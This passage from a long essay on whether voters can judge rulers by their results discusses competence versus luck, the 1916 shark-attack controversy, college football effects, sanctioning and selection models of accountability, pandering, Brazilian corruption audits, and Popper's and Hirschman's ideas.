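The judge starts by assuming that the ruler is average. He then moves his estimate towards the record by that fraction of the distance.

Suppose results are measured as economic growth in percentage points, and the variance is 1 for competence and 9 for luck. After one term the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or one tenth. If the economy grew 3 points faster than it does under an average ruler, the best estimate is that this ruler is only 0.3 points better than average. The weight reaches one half only after nine terms, when it is 9 ÷ (9 + 9).

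| Terms in office | Weight on the record | Chance that a ruler with an above-average record is above average in competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 36 | 0.80 | 85% |

The last column assumes that competence and luck both follow a bell curve. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent, so one term's record is only slightly better than guessing.

Nine four-year terms take thirty-six years, and few elected rulers last that long. An Athenian general could serve nine terms in nine years because he stood for election every year. A corn commissioner who held his post once had only one term on which to be judged.

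The diner has much better evidence than the voter, though he may be no cleverer. If cooks differ widely and luck matters little, the variances might be 9 for competence and 1 for luck, and a single dinner should then get a weight of nine tenths.

Giving a ruler's record little weight doesn't always change how someone should vote. If a voter knows nothing about the challenger except that he is probably average, any above-average record favours the ruler, however little it counts. The weight matters when the voter has to compare the record with other evidence, such as the challenger's plans or his success in another office. The weight applies only to selection, which means using past results to find the ruler who will do better in future. Voting on results may still give rulers a reason to work hard, even when nobody can separate skill from luck.

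The formula is harder to apply to real cases because nobody knows the true variances, rulers get better or worse at their jobs, and one term's bad luck can carry over into the next as debt. But a judge who can see some of the luck can do better than the formula. If he knows that the harvest failed, he can allow for it before he judges the commissioners. Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether voters make such allowances.

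### The sharks of 1916

In the summer of 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and that November President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2002, and again in a 2016 book, that the attacks reduced Wilson's vote. They compared the four counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state, allowing for how each county had voted in 1912 and for hostility to Wilson in counties with strong party machines. He did about 3 percentage points worse in the beach counties. In the beach towns of one of these, Ocean County, they found that his vote fell by about 10 points. They called this "blind retrospection", meaning that people in pain punish whoever is in office, whether or not he could have prevented their pain.

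In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016; journal version 2018), Fowler and Hall checked the claim against all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. In their main test, an attack reduced the vote for the president's party in the county where it happened by half a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed shark attacks matter in general. In 1916 the attacks left resorts three-quarters empty in high season, newspapers across the country covered them, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. Few other attacks had any of these effects. This is a fair answer, but it makes the case less useful as evidence about voters, as Fowler and Hall pointed out, because such a combination is rare. Achen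 and Bartels say the sharks are only one example, and that over the twentieth century voters also punished presidents' parties for most droughts and wet spells.

The two sides also disagree about New Jersey. Fowler and Hall reran the county comparison in 396 ways, changing which counties they classed as affected or as having party machines, and which they left out. The effect was smaller than the original in 91 per cent of these versions, and in 74 per cent it was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Achen and Bartels object that many of the versions get the history wrong, for example by treating the docks of Hudson County as a beach or using a list of party machines from the 1960s. When they tried alternatives they considered historically sensible, they got effects of 2.8 to 3.7 points.

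Much of the argument about Ocean County concerns one small town, Seaside Park, which Achen and Bartels had left out. They believed its 1912 returns included votes from the neighbouring settlement of Seaside Heights, which became a separate borough in 1913. Fowler and Hall found that the town's legal boundaries hadn't changed, so they put it back, and the estimated effect fell from 12.8 points to 5.6. Achen and Bartels then searched the state archives. Seaside Heights had no polling place of its own in 1912, and the official one for its residents was on the mainland, more than 11 miles and two train connections away. In 1913, when the mostly Republican residents of Seaside Heights began to vote separately, the Democratic share in Seaside Park jumped by 10 points. This suggests that residents of the two places had previously voted together.

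Achen and Bartels seem to be right about Seaside Park, but the town had only 90 voters in 1916. Fowler and Hall also compared 34 beach towns with 33 nearby towns across all four beach counties and found a difference of 0.4 points in Wilson's favour. Achen and Bartels question how Fowler and Hall classified the towns in the other three counties, but offer no alternative comparison for those counties.

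The most damaging evidence comes from Fowler and Hall's comparison of coastal and inland counties in 593 state results from presidential elections with no recent shark attack. The gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 per cent of these results, and statistically significant by the usual test in 27 per cent, when about 5 per cent would be expected. Achen and Bartels answer that coasts often differ politically from inland areas for familiar reasons, and that their critics haven't named another cause for the 1916 swing. But if gaps this large are common, the one in New Jersey is weak evidence for any particular cause, even if nobody can name a better one. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) returns to the attacks and their effect on tourism.

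### What a storm reveals about a pilot

Even if the shark attacks lost Wilson votes, the voters weren't necessarily irrational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that events outside a ruler's control change what voters can learn about him, so rational voters may respond to them.

Suppose the passengers on each of 100 ships think their pilot has a 60 per cent chance of being skilled, while a replacement would have a 50 per cent chance. In calm weather skilled and unskilled pilots do equally well, so the passengers learn nothing about their pilots and keep all 100. In a storm the skilled pilots bring their ships in safely and the others damage theirs, so the passengers keep 60 pilots and dismiss 40. They have judged every pilot correctly, but someone who looked only at the totals would see that pilots lose their jobs after storms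 and might wrongly conclude that passengers blame them for the weather.

A disaster can also help incumbents. If passengers had thought their pilots only 40 per cent likely to be skilled, they would have dismissed them all in calm weather and kept 40 after a storm. A researcher therefore can't tell whether voters are rational just by checking whether disasters hurt incumbents on average. In the earlier formula, a storm may increase the part of the result that depends on competence.

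The same doubt affects many studies of weather and voting. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, cites research on India in which governing coalitions lost 3.25 percentage points when rainfall was one standard deviation from the ideal. Farmers may have been blaming politicians for the rain or judging how well the politicians helped them.

According to Fowler and Hall, Achen and Bartels found no sign that voters punished leaders for plagues of locusts or the Spanish flu, and criticised voters for that as well, since a rational public could have held its leaders to account for both. Fowler and Hall object that a test proves little if either result would count against the voters. Achen and Bartels reply that suffering affects elections only when politicians or groups present it as a political failure, and that nobody had done so in either case. This makes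 their findings consistent, but it also means that voters' judgments depend partly on who tells them whom to blame, which is a different weakness from blindness.

### Football and the vote

Football avoids this ambiguity, because voters can't learn how well a senator handles trouble from a lost game. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, studied American college football games in the ten days before an election. A win by the local team raised the incumbent party's vote share by 1.61 percentage points in elections for president, governor and senator, and the effect was larger for teams with stronger support. This is probably because happy people are kinder to whoever is in power. In a survey experiment, the effect shrank when the researchers made people more aware of the reasons for their mood.

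Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes accepted that the study was well designed but suspected that its result was a fluke. They describe their tests in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*. They reasoned that if the effect were real, it should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent himself is running, and that professional football should have a similar effect. In 2015 they reported that none of these predictions held.

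Two members of the original team then joined a new study, *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* (2023), by Graham, Huber and colleagues. The team added more recent elections and published its analysis plan in advance. The estimated effects of football weakened but mostly kept the same direction, which the researchers considered broadly supportive of the original finding. Fowler and Montagnes disagreed, pointing out that most of the data came from the original study, so the combined result would lean the same way even if that study had been a fluke. They also noted that most of the estimates from the new data alone were in the opposite direction.

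In another reply, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), Graham and colleagues conceded that the original finding was overstated. But they said that Fowler and Montagnes had misidentified which years were new, and that the new data strengthened the finding once this was corrected. The dispute is over the elections of 1980 to 1984, which the original study included in its basic comparison but not in the tests that adjusted for which team bookmakers expected to win. Fowler and Montagnes think these elections are therefore old data, since a fluke in the basic comparison would probably show up in the adjusted tests too.

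The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a position between the two in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022). He doubts that the effect is exactly zero, but expects it to be small and to vary from place to place. If football, shark attacks and many similar events all had large effects, he argues, they would obscure one another and researchers couldn't detect any of them. In reply, Fowler agreed that the effect was probably negligible rather than zero.

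If sports results affect votes, Ireland should be a good place to see it. The county teams in Gaelic football and hurling largely match electoral districts, and a country of 4.9 million people buys about 1.5 million tickets a year for the two championships. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, compared results in these sports with general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019. Wins and losses made no consistent difference to incumbents or to candidates from governing parties. Opinions of the prime minister also did not differ between people interviewed shortly before important matches and those interviewed shortly after. Müller and Kneafsey suggest that Irish voters may know their local politicians well enough not to rely on mood, so the finding may not apply to American elections.

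There isn't much evidence that voters make large mistakes about events that plainly have nothing to do with government, such as football matches. This helps the user argument, but these are easy cases. A voter who knows that a senator isn't responsible for a lost match can still have no idea how much of a recession was the government's fault.

### Knowing whom to blame

Even when a government did cause a result, citizens may not know which part of the government was responsible. Responsibility is clear when one disciplined party has a majority and can pass what it likes. It is unclear when several parties govern together, when the government lacks a majority, or when the opposition controls a second chamber or important committees. In 1993, G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten compared elections in industrialised democracies and found that the economy had a stronger effect on the vote for governing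 parties where responsibility was clearer.

The formula suggests why. Suppose three parties govern together, each with a third of the influence over the result, and the variances are still 1 for each party's competence and 9 for luck. The proper weight on the record after one term is then one twenty-eighth for judging any one party, instead of one tenth. A voter who pays little attention to the economy under a coalition may therefore be reasoning well.

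Clear responsibility helps voters identify which politicians to judge for a result, but it doesn't show how much those politicians contributed to it. Voters under a single-party government could blame it entirely for a worldwide recession. Countries also have good reasons to divide power, such as protecting minorities, and may accept less clarity in return.

Athens made both mistakes at once in 406 BCE. Its generals won a sea battle near the islands of Arginusae but failed to rescue the crews of their damaged ships, which they blamed on a storm. The assembly condemned them all in a single vote, without considering what each man had done, and the city executed the six who had come home. Aristotle's user knew that the sailors had drowned, but he couldn't tell from that which general, if any, could have saved them.

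### Comparing a ruler with his neighbours

A citizen can remove some of the luck from a result by comparing it with the average result of many similar countries. Suppose that 8 of the 9 units of variance due to luck come from the world economy, which affects every country equally, and 1 comes from local events. The comparison removes the 8 shared units, so the weight after one term becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half. Without the comparison, reaching that weight took nine terms.

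In 2012, Mark Kayser and Michael Peress tested whether voters compare their country's economy with others. They divided each country's economic growth into a part it shared with other countries and a part of its own. If voters looked only at total growth, both parts should affect the government's vote equally, whereas voters who made a perfect comparison would ignore the shared part. Kayser and Peress found that voters responded more to the country's own part. Voters needn't follow foreign economies to do this, because journalists may already have made the comparison when they describe the economy as strong or weak. Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville have since disputed the evidence that voters make this comparison.

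Comparing a country's results with those of other countries has limits as a way to judge its ruler. World events don't affect every country equally, so a rise in the price of oil will make the ruler of an oil-exporting country look better. If every government makes the same mistake, each will look average. Citizens also have to trust statisticians for the comparison, since they live under only one of the governments.

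### When nobody knows what policies cause

In his book *Power Without Knowledge*, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that either citizens or experts know enough about the effects of policies to say what a government has caused.

Gunn (2020) sets out Friedman's argument in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*. Friedman uses "technocracy", which usually means rule by experts, for any political system that tries to solve people's social and economic problems. Ordinary voters take part in it whenever they judge what would reduce unemployment or crime, so he calls them "citizen-technocrats". Whoever does the judging needs to know how widespread a problem is, what causes it, whether a proposed solution works, and what the solution costs. A citizen who uses a government has some evidence of how widespread a problem is, since he knows whether he himself is out of work, but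 he learns much less about the rest.

Experts have trouble judging the effects of policies too, because most policies work by changing what people do, and what people do depends on how they interpret the policy. Their interpretations come from beliefs that vary from person to person and may differ from the expert's. If a city limits the price of bread, bakers who expect the limit to end soon may go on baking, while others who fear a lower one may close their shops. An official can't predict the supply of bread unless he knows what the bakers believe. According to Friedman, economists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that people all respond to incentives in the same mechanical way.

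Friedman draws on Walter Lippmann, whom Dewey was answering when he made his remark about the shoe. Lippmann thought that society produces far more information than anyone can take in, so people notice mainly what fits the ideas they already have. Dewey hoped that journalists and social scientists would give the public the facts it needed. Friedman replies that journalists and social scientists select facts in the same way as everyone else, and that Dewey never explained what would make their selection a fair sample.

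A mistaken theory about what causes unemployment is a worse problem for judging by results than ordinary bad luck. Luck tends to average out over many terms, but a judge with a mistaken theory may misread every term in the same direction.

One reply is that the objection doesn't help the critic in the *Politics*, who wanted experts to do the judging. If experts don't know what policies cause either, their superior knowledge is no reason to give them the audit. But this reply shows only that experts judge no better than citizens, and Aristotle wanted to show that users judge well.

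Friedman himself limits the objection. People who went to the same schools and follow the same news share many ideas, so their behaviour may be fairly predictable. He recommends that social scientists investigate case by case how much people's ideas differ, as historians do when they study what people in the past believed. Officials might then be able to trace the effects of some policies but not others. Some public work hardly depends on anyone's interpretation, so a resident can still credit the street cleaners with a clean street.

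Ten scholars responded to the book in the symposium that Gunn introduces. He says most of them accepted Friedman's account of how people form ideas, or left it alone, and turned to democratic theory for alternatives to technocracy. A democrat can argue that people have a right to choose their rulers whether or not they understand economics, but this justifies the people's authority without showing that they judge well, so it gives up the user argument. Gunn also asks whether it is safe to fall back on democratic theory. Friedman believes that the ideas people happen to meet determine their opinions, which is awkward for liberals who respect opinions as the product of free reflection.

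Another reply, closer to Aristotle, is that a guest can recognise a good cook without knowing the recipe. Similarly, the formula for competence and luck doesn't require a theory of how policies work. If one ruler's country keeps doing better than similar countries, that is evidence in his favour even if nobody can explain his success.

Friedman could answer that this assumes a ruler's competence stays the same from one term to the next. A policy may have worked because of what people believed at the time, and may fail when their beliefs change. The reply is therefore more convincing for officials who do similar work in similar conditions every year. A corn commissioner who served nine times would leave a record that his neighbours could use, but a lawgiver gives a city its constitution only once.

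## Turning a verdict into control over rulers

A citizen who can trace a bad year to the magistrate responsible can judge how that magistrate governed, which may be all he needs at an audit. An election also requires him to predict how candidates will govern, and a user has less authority about that. Citizens therefore need some way to use their judgment of last year to get better government next year.

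### The dinner still in preparation

The argument that users have less authority over the future comes from Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), a dialogue about knowledge. Socrates examines the sophist Protagoras's claim that man is the measure of all things, so that whatever seems true to someone is true for him. Socrates expects Protagoras to admit that, although each city may decide for itself what is just, some advisers judge better than others which laws will benefit it. Laws aim at future benefits, so Socrates asks whether each person is also the measure of what hasn't happened yet.

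If a man thinks he is about to have a fever and his doctor disagrees, they can't both be right. A farmer can predict better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet. A musician even knows better than a gymnastics teacher which music the teacher himself will find tuneful. The line Lucian quoted about a feast still in preparation is another example, since the cook can predict better than an untrained guest how much pleasure the feast will give.

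Socrates says that they needn't argue yet about what is pleasant to each person now or was in the past. The guest therefore loses his authority only over the meal to come, not over the one he has eaten. But that is enough to support Aristotle's critic on elections, who can accept everything Aristotle says about houses and dinners and still claim that experts can best foresee which candidate the people will be glad they chose.

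The guest can reply that he has eaten this cook's food before. If the cook knows he will lose his job over a bad dinner, he will take more trouble over the next one. The guest can also keep the cooks whose dinners he liked and expect more of the same. Political scientists call the first method sanctioning and the second selection. The distinction matters here because the two can require opposite votes, though Olken tells students in his MIT lectures that for many purposes it doesn't matter.

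### Working for another term

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another if he has a duty to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish him for how he does it. Sanctioning relies on the power to reward or punish. It requires only that rulers want to keep their posts, and it could work even if they were all equally able.

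An early mathematical version appears in Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973). In the model, a politician pays the same taxes and wants the same public goods as everyone else, but he also takes a share of whatever the government overpays its suppliers. His share grows with public spending, so he spends more than the citizens want. They re-elect him only if he keeps spending below a certain level. If they set that level too low, he does better to take what he can and lose the next election, so they have to tolerate some excess. Their control is only partly effective, and depends on his salary, how often he faces election and how much he can make from the overpayments.

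A simpler example shows when the threat of dismissal makes a ruler work hard. Suppose that working hard for a term reduces a ruler's comfort by 3, in whatever units he measures it, and that another term is worth 12 to him. The result is good with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't. Citizens can't see his effort, so they re-elect him after a good result and dismiss him after a bad one. Hard work raises his chance of another term by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 to him. This is more than the 3 he loses by working hard, so he works hard.

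If the gap between the two probabilities falls to 0.2, hard work is worth only 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, and the ruler stops working hard. Luck or the citizens' own mistakes could narrow the gap. Suppose citizens misread one result in six, mistaking a good year for a bad one or the reverse. A hard-working ruler then wins their approval with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7, while a lazy one still wins it with probability 0.5. The gap is now 0.2, so citizens who judge correctly five times out of six have no control over this ruler.

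Citizens can regain control over a ruler by making office more attractive, since at a gap of 0.2 he will work if another term is worth more than 15. They can also fine him when they dismiss him. With a fine of 4, he stands to lose 16 in total, so hard work is worth 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 to him. Athens had to rely on penalties for most of its officials because they had no second term to lose.

Sanctioning also punishes rulers who did nothing wrong. Even if citizens never misread a result, the hard-working ruler in the example loses his post one time in five. Citizens can't forgive him whenever he blames bad luck, because a lazy ruler would give the same excuse.

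Ferejohn used his model to show how a ruler can play divided voters off against each other, and also to work out what a single voter should demand. The ruler sees how favourable conditions are before he decides how hard to work, while the voter sees only the result. The ruler does just enough to meet the voter's target when conditions are good, and nothing when they are so bad that meeting it would take too much effort. A higher target therefore produces more when he meets it, but makes him give up more often. Ferejohn concluded that the voter should set the same target every term.

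In 2023 Germán Gieczewski and Christopher Li found a mistake in this step. A ruler works partly to win later terms, so a target that will be hard to meet in future makes his office less valuable to him now. The voter does better to start with a demanding target and relax it over time. In the special case they solve, the ruler's chance of re-election rises from 50 per cent in the first term to 62 in the second and 66 in the third, and eventually approaches 68. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023), study a similar model in which the voter can use the ruler's whole record, and some rulers may eventually become impossible to dismiss.

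In these models, voters who grow lenient are rewarding a ruler for earlier work that he did in the hope of an easier future, though they may seem inattentive. A real electorate probably could not do this deliberately, because many of the people voting in ten years' time will never have promised leniency and may prefer someone new.

### Keeping the better ruler

The same doubt applies to any threat of dismissal. In Ferejohn's model, the voter can always carry it out because all politicians are identical, so the voter loses nothing by replacing one. Fearon pointed out that when politicians differ, voters want whoever will govern best next time, and that may be the person they threatened to dismiss.

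Suppose that citizens think their general has a 70 per cent chance of being skilled, while his likely replacement has a 50 per cent chance. Skilled generals have a good year with probability 0.8 and unskilled ones with probability 0.7. After a bad year, the chance that this general is skilled falls to about 61 per cent, so he is still the better choice. If the citizens dismiss him, they carry out their threat but replace him with someone less likely to be skilled. If they keep him, he learns that he can have a bad year without losing his post, and he has less reason to work hard the next year.

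The two aims don't always conflict. If good rulers are those who work hard without a threat, a voter who dismisses lazy rulers also selects good ones. Voters' wish to select an able ruler can also create the threat of dismissal that makes him work. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models a politician who serves one term, faces an election, and does as little as possible if he wins a second term, because no further election follows. Citizens know this, so they care only about whether he is more able than the challenger. He doesn't know how able he is, but a good result will make him look able, so he works hard in his first term.

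An official's effort can make it harder for citizens to judge his ability. Suppose that with little effort a skilled official repairs 8 lengths of city wall in a year and an unskilled one repairs 4. If hard work raises these figures to 10 and 9, the citizens get more wall, but a little luck with the weather can now hide the difference between the two men. Ashworth and colleagues call effort and ability "substitutes" in this case. Effort and ability are "complements" if hard work widens the difference, say to 14 and 6, and citizens then learn more about an official's ability from his results when he tries harder.

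Effort and ability can be complements or substitutes in the same job. An official on good terms with his staff gets more from an hour spent designing an ambitious reform than one they dislike, because they will work to carry it out. An hour spent checking that the staff are doing their jobs makes more difference for the official they dislike. When effort and ability are substitutes, citizens can be worse off with harder-working rulers if the extra work adds little this year and the citizens choose much less well for the next. When they are complements, more effort is always better for the citizens.

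A ruler's effort affects what citizens can learn from results, which in turn affects how much the ruler gains from effort. Ashworth and colleagues show that two cities with identical institutions can therefore settle into different habits, with rulers working harder in one than in the other. So studying the laws of a city such as Athens might not be enough to tell how well its citizens controlled their officials.

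Brazil offers some evidence that the prospect of re-election makes rulers behave better. Using government audits, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011) that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors in their second and last term. Second-term mayors had had longer to learn how to steal, which may explain part of the difference. But voters had chosen them twice, so if voters were good at selecting honest mayors, they should have stolen less.

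### Doing what looks right

If the election comes before the results do, a ruler who wants to keep his post has to look as though he will produce good results. Political scientists call it pandering when he chooses a popular policy that he has reason to think is wrong.

*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) analyses when pandering to voters helps a ruler. According to a summary by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2011), a ruler who made the popular choice loses only if voters find out in time that it was a mistake, whereas one who made the unpopular choice wins only if they find out in time that it was right.

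Suppose an assembly wants to send a fleet to Sicily, but a general has information that staying at home is 60 per cent likely to be the better policy. Let q be the probability that the citizens learn which policy was right before they vote.

- If he sails, he keeps his post with probability 0.4q + (1 − q).
- If he stays, he keeps it with probability 0.6q.

Staying is safer for his career only if q is more than five sixths. If q is lower, sailing is better for his career, even though he expects the expedition to fail.

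Rulers don't always have to pander. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that a ruler can sometimes improve his chances of re-election with an unpopular policy that serves the public, but also that he sometimes has an incentive to choose one that is both unpopular and harmful. A ruler whom voters already intend to dismiss might gamble in this way, since only a surprising success could save him. Their theory takes into account how competent the ruler is, how good his challenger is and how likely voters are to learn the policy's consequences before they vote.

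American presidents behave roughly as this suggests. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* (2004) reports that Canes-Wrone and Shotts found presidents most responsive to public opinion as re-election approached. Presidents whose approval ratings were well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A president who is almost certain to win or lose has less to gain from one more popular decision.

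In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that elections let the public remove officials who don't share its interests, but tempt the others to pander by following public opinion against their own judgement. They concluded that officials who never face re-election, such as judges, are most useful where the public knows little about the right decision, where learning about it is difficult, and where the consequences are slow to appear. This supports Aristotle's critic for some technical offices. The case for exempting a corn commissioner from re-election would be weak, because buyers learn the price of bread every day.

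Citizens can reduce the problem by watching their rulers more closely, but only if they watch the right things. Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that seeing the consequences of a ruler's decisions helps citizens, but seeing the decisions themselves can do harm.

Suppose a general has to choose between two roads, only one of which is safe. Half the generals are excellent and always have the right information, while the rest are ordinary and have it 70 per cent of the time. No general knows which kind he is, but everyone knows that the coast road is the safe one six times out of ten.

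If the citizens learn only whether the army arrived safely, each general does best to follow his information, and 85 per cent of the armies arrive safely. Suppose instead that the citizens see which road he takes and have to vote before the army arrives. If all generals followed their information, excellent ones would take the coast road 60 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 54 per cent, so taking it would make a general look slightly more likely to be excellent. A general who wants re-election will then take the coast road whatever his scouts tell him. Only 60 per cent of the armies arrive safely, and because every general makes the same choice, the citizens learn nothing about which generals are excellent.

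In this example the harm disappears if the citizens see the road and also wait for the result. Prat's argument is more general, and he identifies conditions under which watching a decision does harm even when the result is also visible. Some choices may look so much like what an able person would do that people make them for the sake of their reputation. Aristotle's guest is therefore sometimes better off staying out of the kitchen, because a cook who has to look competent while he works may avoid an unusual method that would have produced a better dinner.

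The result applies to decisions that call for judgement. Watching a treasurer count the city's silver doesn't tempt him to ignore what he knows, and it may stop him from stealing any of it.

### Telling voters what their rulers did

In all of these models, citizens act on what they know about their rulers. In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the findings and passed them to the press. The lottery decided which municipalities were audited before the local elections of October 2004 and which were audited afterwards.

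In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used this timing as an experiment. Among mayors with the same number of corrupt acts in their audit reports, they compared those whose reports were published before the election with those whose reports were published after it. Where the auditors had found two corrupt acts, publishing the report before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news. In places with a station, a report that found no corruption helped the mayor, apparently because voters had suspected some.

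These voters did what Aristotle hoped citizens would do, but they needed help because people can't detect theft just by using a road. Professional auditors found the theft and the voters punished it, much as Athenian auditors prepared cases for a jury.

A larger project by Thad Dunning and colleagues, reported in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), had more discouraging results. They coordinated randomised trials by separate teams so that the findings would be comparable. They planned seven trials in six countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and completed all but the one in India. Shortly before an election, each team gave some voters information about their politicians' performance, such as whether a mayor had misspent money or how a legislator had done his job. They published their plan for combining the results before they saw any data.

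On average, the information made no detectable difference to how people voted, whether it was better or worse than they had expected. The researchers had committed to a single analysis, so they could not have picked the trials or measures that suited them. This makes the result stronger evidence about ordinary information campaigns than any one of the trials.

In one of the trials, in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus André Melo told voters whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. People said they would punish an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but learning the same thing about their real mayor had no noticeable effect on their votes. Voters may sincerely dislike corruption but care more about jobs, clinics or loyalty to a local political family.

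Both sets of findings could be true. The audits studied by Ferraz and Finan became public news, which everyone heard at once and rival candidates could repeat throughout the campaign. The coordinated trials mostly informed voters individually, through leaflets, text messages or short videos from organisations they may not have trusted. A voter who reads privately that his mayor is a thief doesn't know whether his neighbours have read it too. The trials suggest that a true report isn't enough to change an election, but they don't show that voters ignore performance.

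Exposure can also deter corruption without relying on voters. In a 2018 study with Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that municipalities with an earlier audit had 8 per cent less corruption in a later one. They estimated that most of the reduction came from the risk of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Punishment outside elections is closer to how the Athenian audit worked.

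### Dismissal without bloodshed

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theorists had been wrong to ask who should rule, the question that opens Aristotle's chapter 10. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed asking instead how to organise a city so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He called a government democratic if the people can remove it without bloodshed, and tyrannical if they can remove it only by revolution. He opened the book with the line from Pericles' speech about devising and judging policies.

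Popper's view suits the user argument because under it, voters have an easier task than choosing the best candidate. They have to recognise that a government has been bad, as diners judge a meal they have eaten, but they don't have to know how to govern or agree on an ideal ruler. Estlund's list of evils, such as war and famine, might be enough for them to agree that a particular government should be removed.

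But voters who dismiss one ruler also install another, so they have to look ahead to some extent. A mediocre government may be better than its likely successor. Popper answers that the people can dismiss the successor too. This is a good answer when mistakes do little harm and elections are frequent. It is also a reason to judge a constitution by how easily citizens can correct a bad choice, as well as by how often they choose well.

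Voters must also be able to dismiss a government in practice. In a 1988 article for *The Economist*, Popper argued against proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. It tends to produce coalitions, and a party that loses votes may return to power by joining the next one. He preferred two large parties, because a heavy defeat then removes a government and forces the losers to examine their mistakes. But voters with only two parties to choose from may have to keep a bad government because they think the alternative is worse.

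### Leaving the table

A guest who dislikes the food can go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means complaining in the hope of improvement. Customers mostly use exit and citizens mostly use voice, but both can use either. In Plato's *Crito*, the personified laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who dislikes them may take his property and leave. Few could have done so easily, because a man who moved to another city usually lost his vote and often his right to own land.

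Exit has an advantage for the user argument because a person can leave without getting a jury or a majority to agree with him. Jeffrey Friedman, who doubts that citizens know what government policies cause, thinks that exit also requires less knowledge. Someone who changes schools or employers has to judge only his own situation, while a voter has to judge how a policy affects millions of strangers. *Architects and Engineers* (Moore 2021) describes Friedman's proposal for an "exitocracy", in which the state would leave people to choose among competing providers wherever it could. It would also redistribute wealth, because people without money can't afford to leave.

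Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. He was puzzled that the Nigerian railways performed so badly even though they had to compete with lorries. He suggested that competition had removed the customers who would have complained most forcefully. The state covered the railways' losses, so they could do without those customers' money, and nobody who remained put enough pressure on the managers to improve. Similarly, if the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to demand better ones.

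Moore raises a different difficulty. Someone has to decide which problems to leave to individual choice. A householder can build a watertight wall around his property, and companies can compete to sell him the best one. But the wall sends the water onto his neighbours' land, and they may want the city to manage the flood for everyone. According to Moore, people in Miami disagree about this, and some buildings there already have private sea walls. Citizens can't use exit to decide where exit should apply, so they need experts, a vote or both.

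Moore also points out that people don't experience the risk of a flood the way they experience a flood. A householder whose cellar is dry this year may conclude that he doesn't need a wall, and he won't learn from using the house that he is wrong until the water comes in.

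## Results that come late or cannot be undone

The user argument works best when citizens have already lived with a ruler's results, but the results may come after the vote. A guest tastes his dinner on the evening the cook serves it, whereas a sea wall may make no difference for thirty years, and by then the officials who paid for it, or refused to, will have left office. Results may also depend on a disaster so rare that most rulers never face it, however careless they are. Or they may be irreversible, so that citizens can do nothing about them even if they judge them correctly.

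One policy can have all of these problems, but they are separate. A pension fund that will run out in forty years is a distant problem that a legislature can still fix. An earthquake is rare but could happen tomorrow. An execution cannot be undone, but it takes effect at once.

### Paying now for a benefit later

Suppose a magistrate can spend 5 now on drains that will prevent a loss of 20 in year 12. Money invested at 3 per cent a year grows by a factor of about 1.43 in twelve years, so preventing the loss is worth 20 ÷ 1.43, or about 14, today. That is nearly three times what the drains cost. But citizens who vote at the end of year 4 have seen only the cost, so a magistrate who built nothing looks better to them because he spent 5 less. Whoever holds office in year 12 will get the credit for preventing the loss, even if he opposed the drains.

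Even perfectly patient citizens would wrongly reject the drains if they judged only by results, because in year 4 there is no result to judge. Citizens who knew about the benefit would have to be very impatient to reject them, since preventing the loss is worth less than the drains cost only at interest rates above about 12 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, it is worth 6.4 today.

To reward the magistrate in time, citizens have to believe a forecast that the flood will come and the drains will hold. They are then like the guest in the *Theaetetus* whose opinion of a dinner still being prepared is worth less than the cook's.

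### Judging a term by its last year

Voters may have trouble judging even a four-year term they have just lived through. American presidential election results closely follow the economy in the election year but hardly reflect the three years before it. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, used surveys and experiments to find out why.

Healy and Lenz asked voters how they judged a president's economic record, and most said they gave all four years about equal weight, with a little extra for the recent ones. But when shown graphs of the economy in each year of a term, without the president's name, people consistently preferred the economy of Bill Clinton's first term, which ended well, to that of Jimmy Carter's term, which ended badly but had higher total growth.

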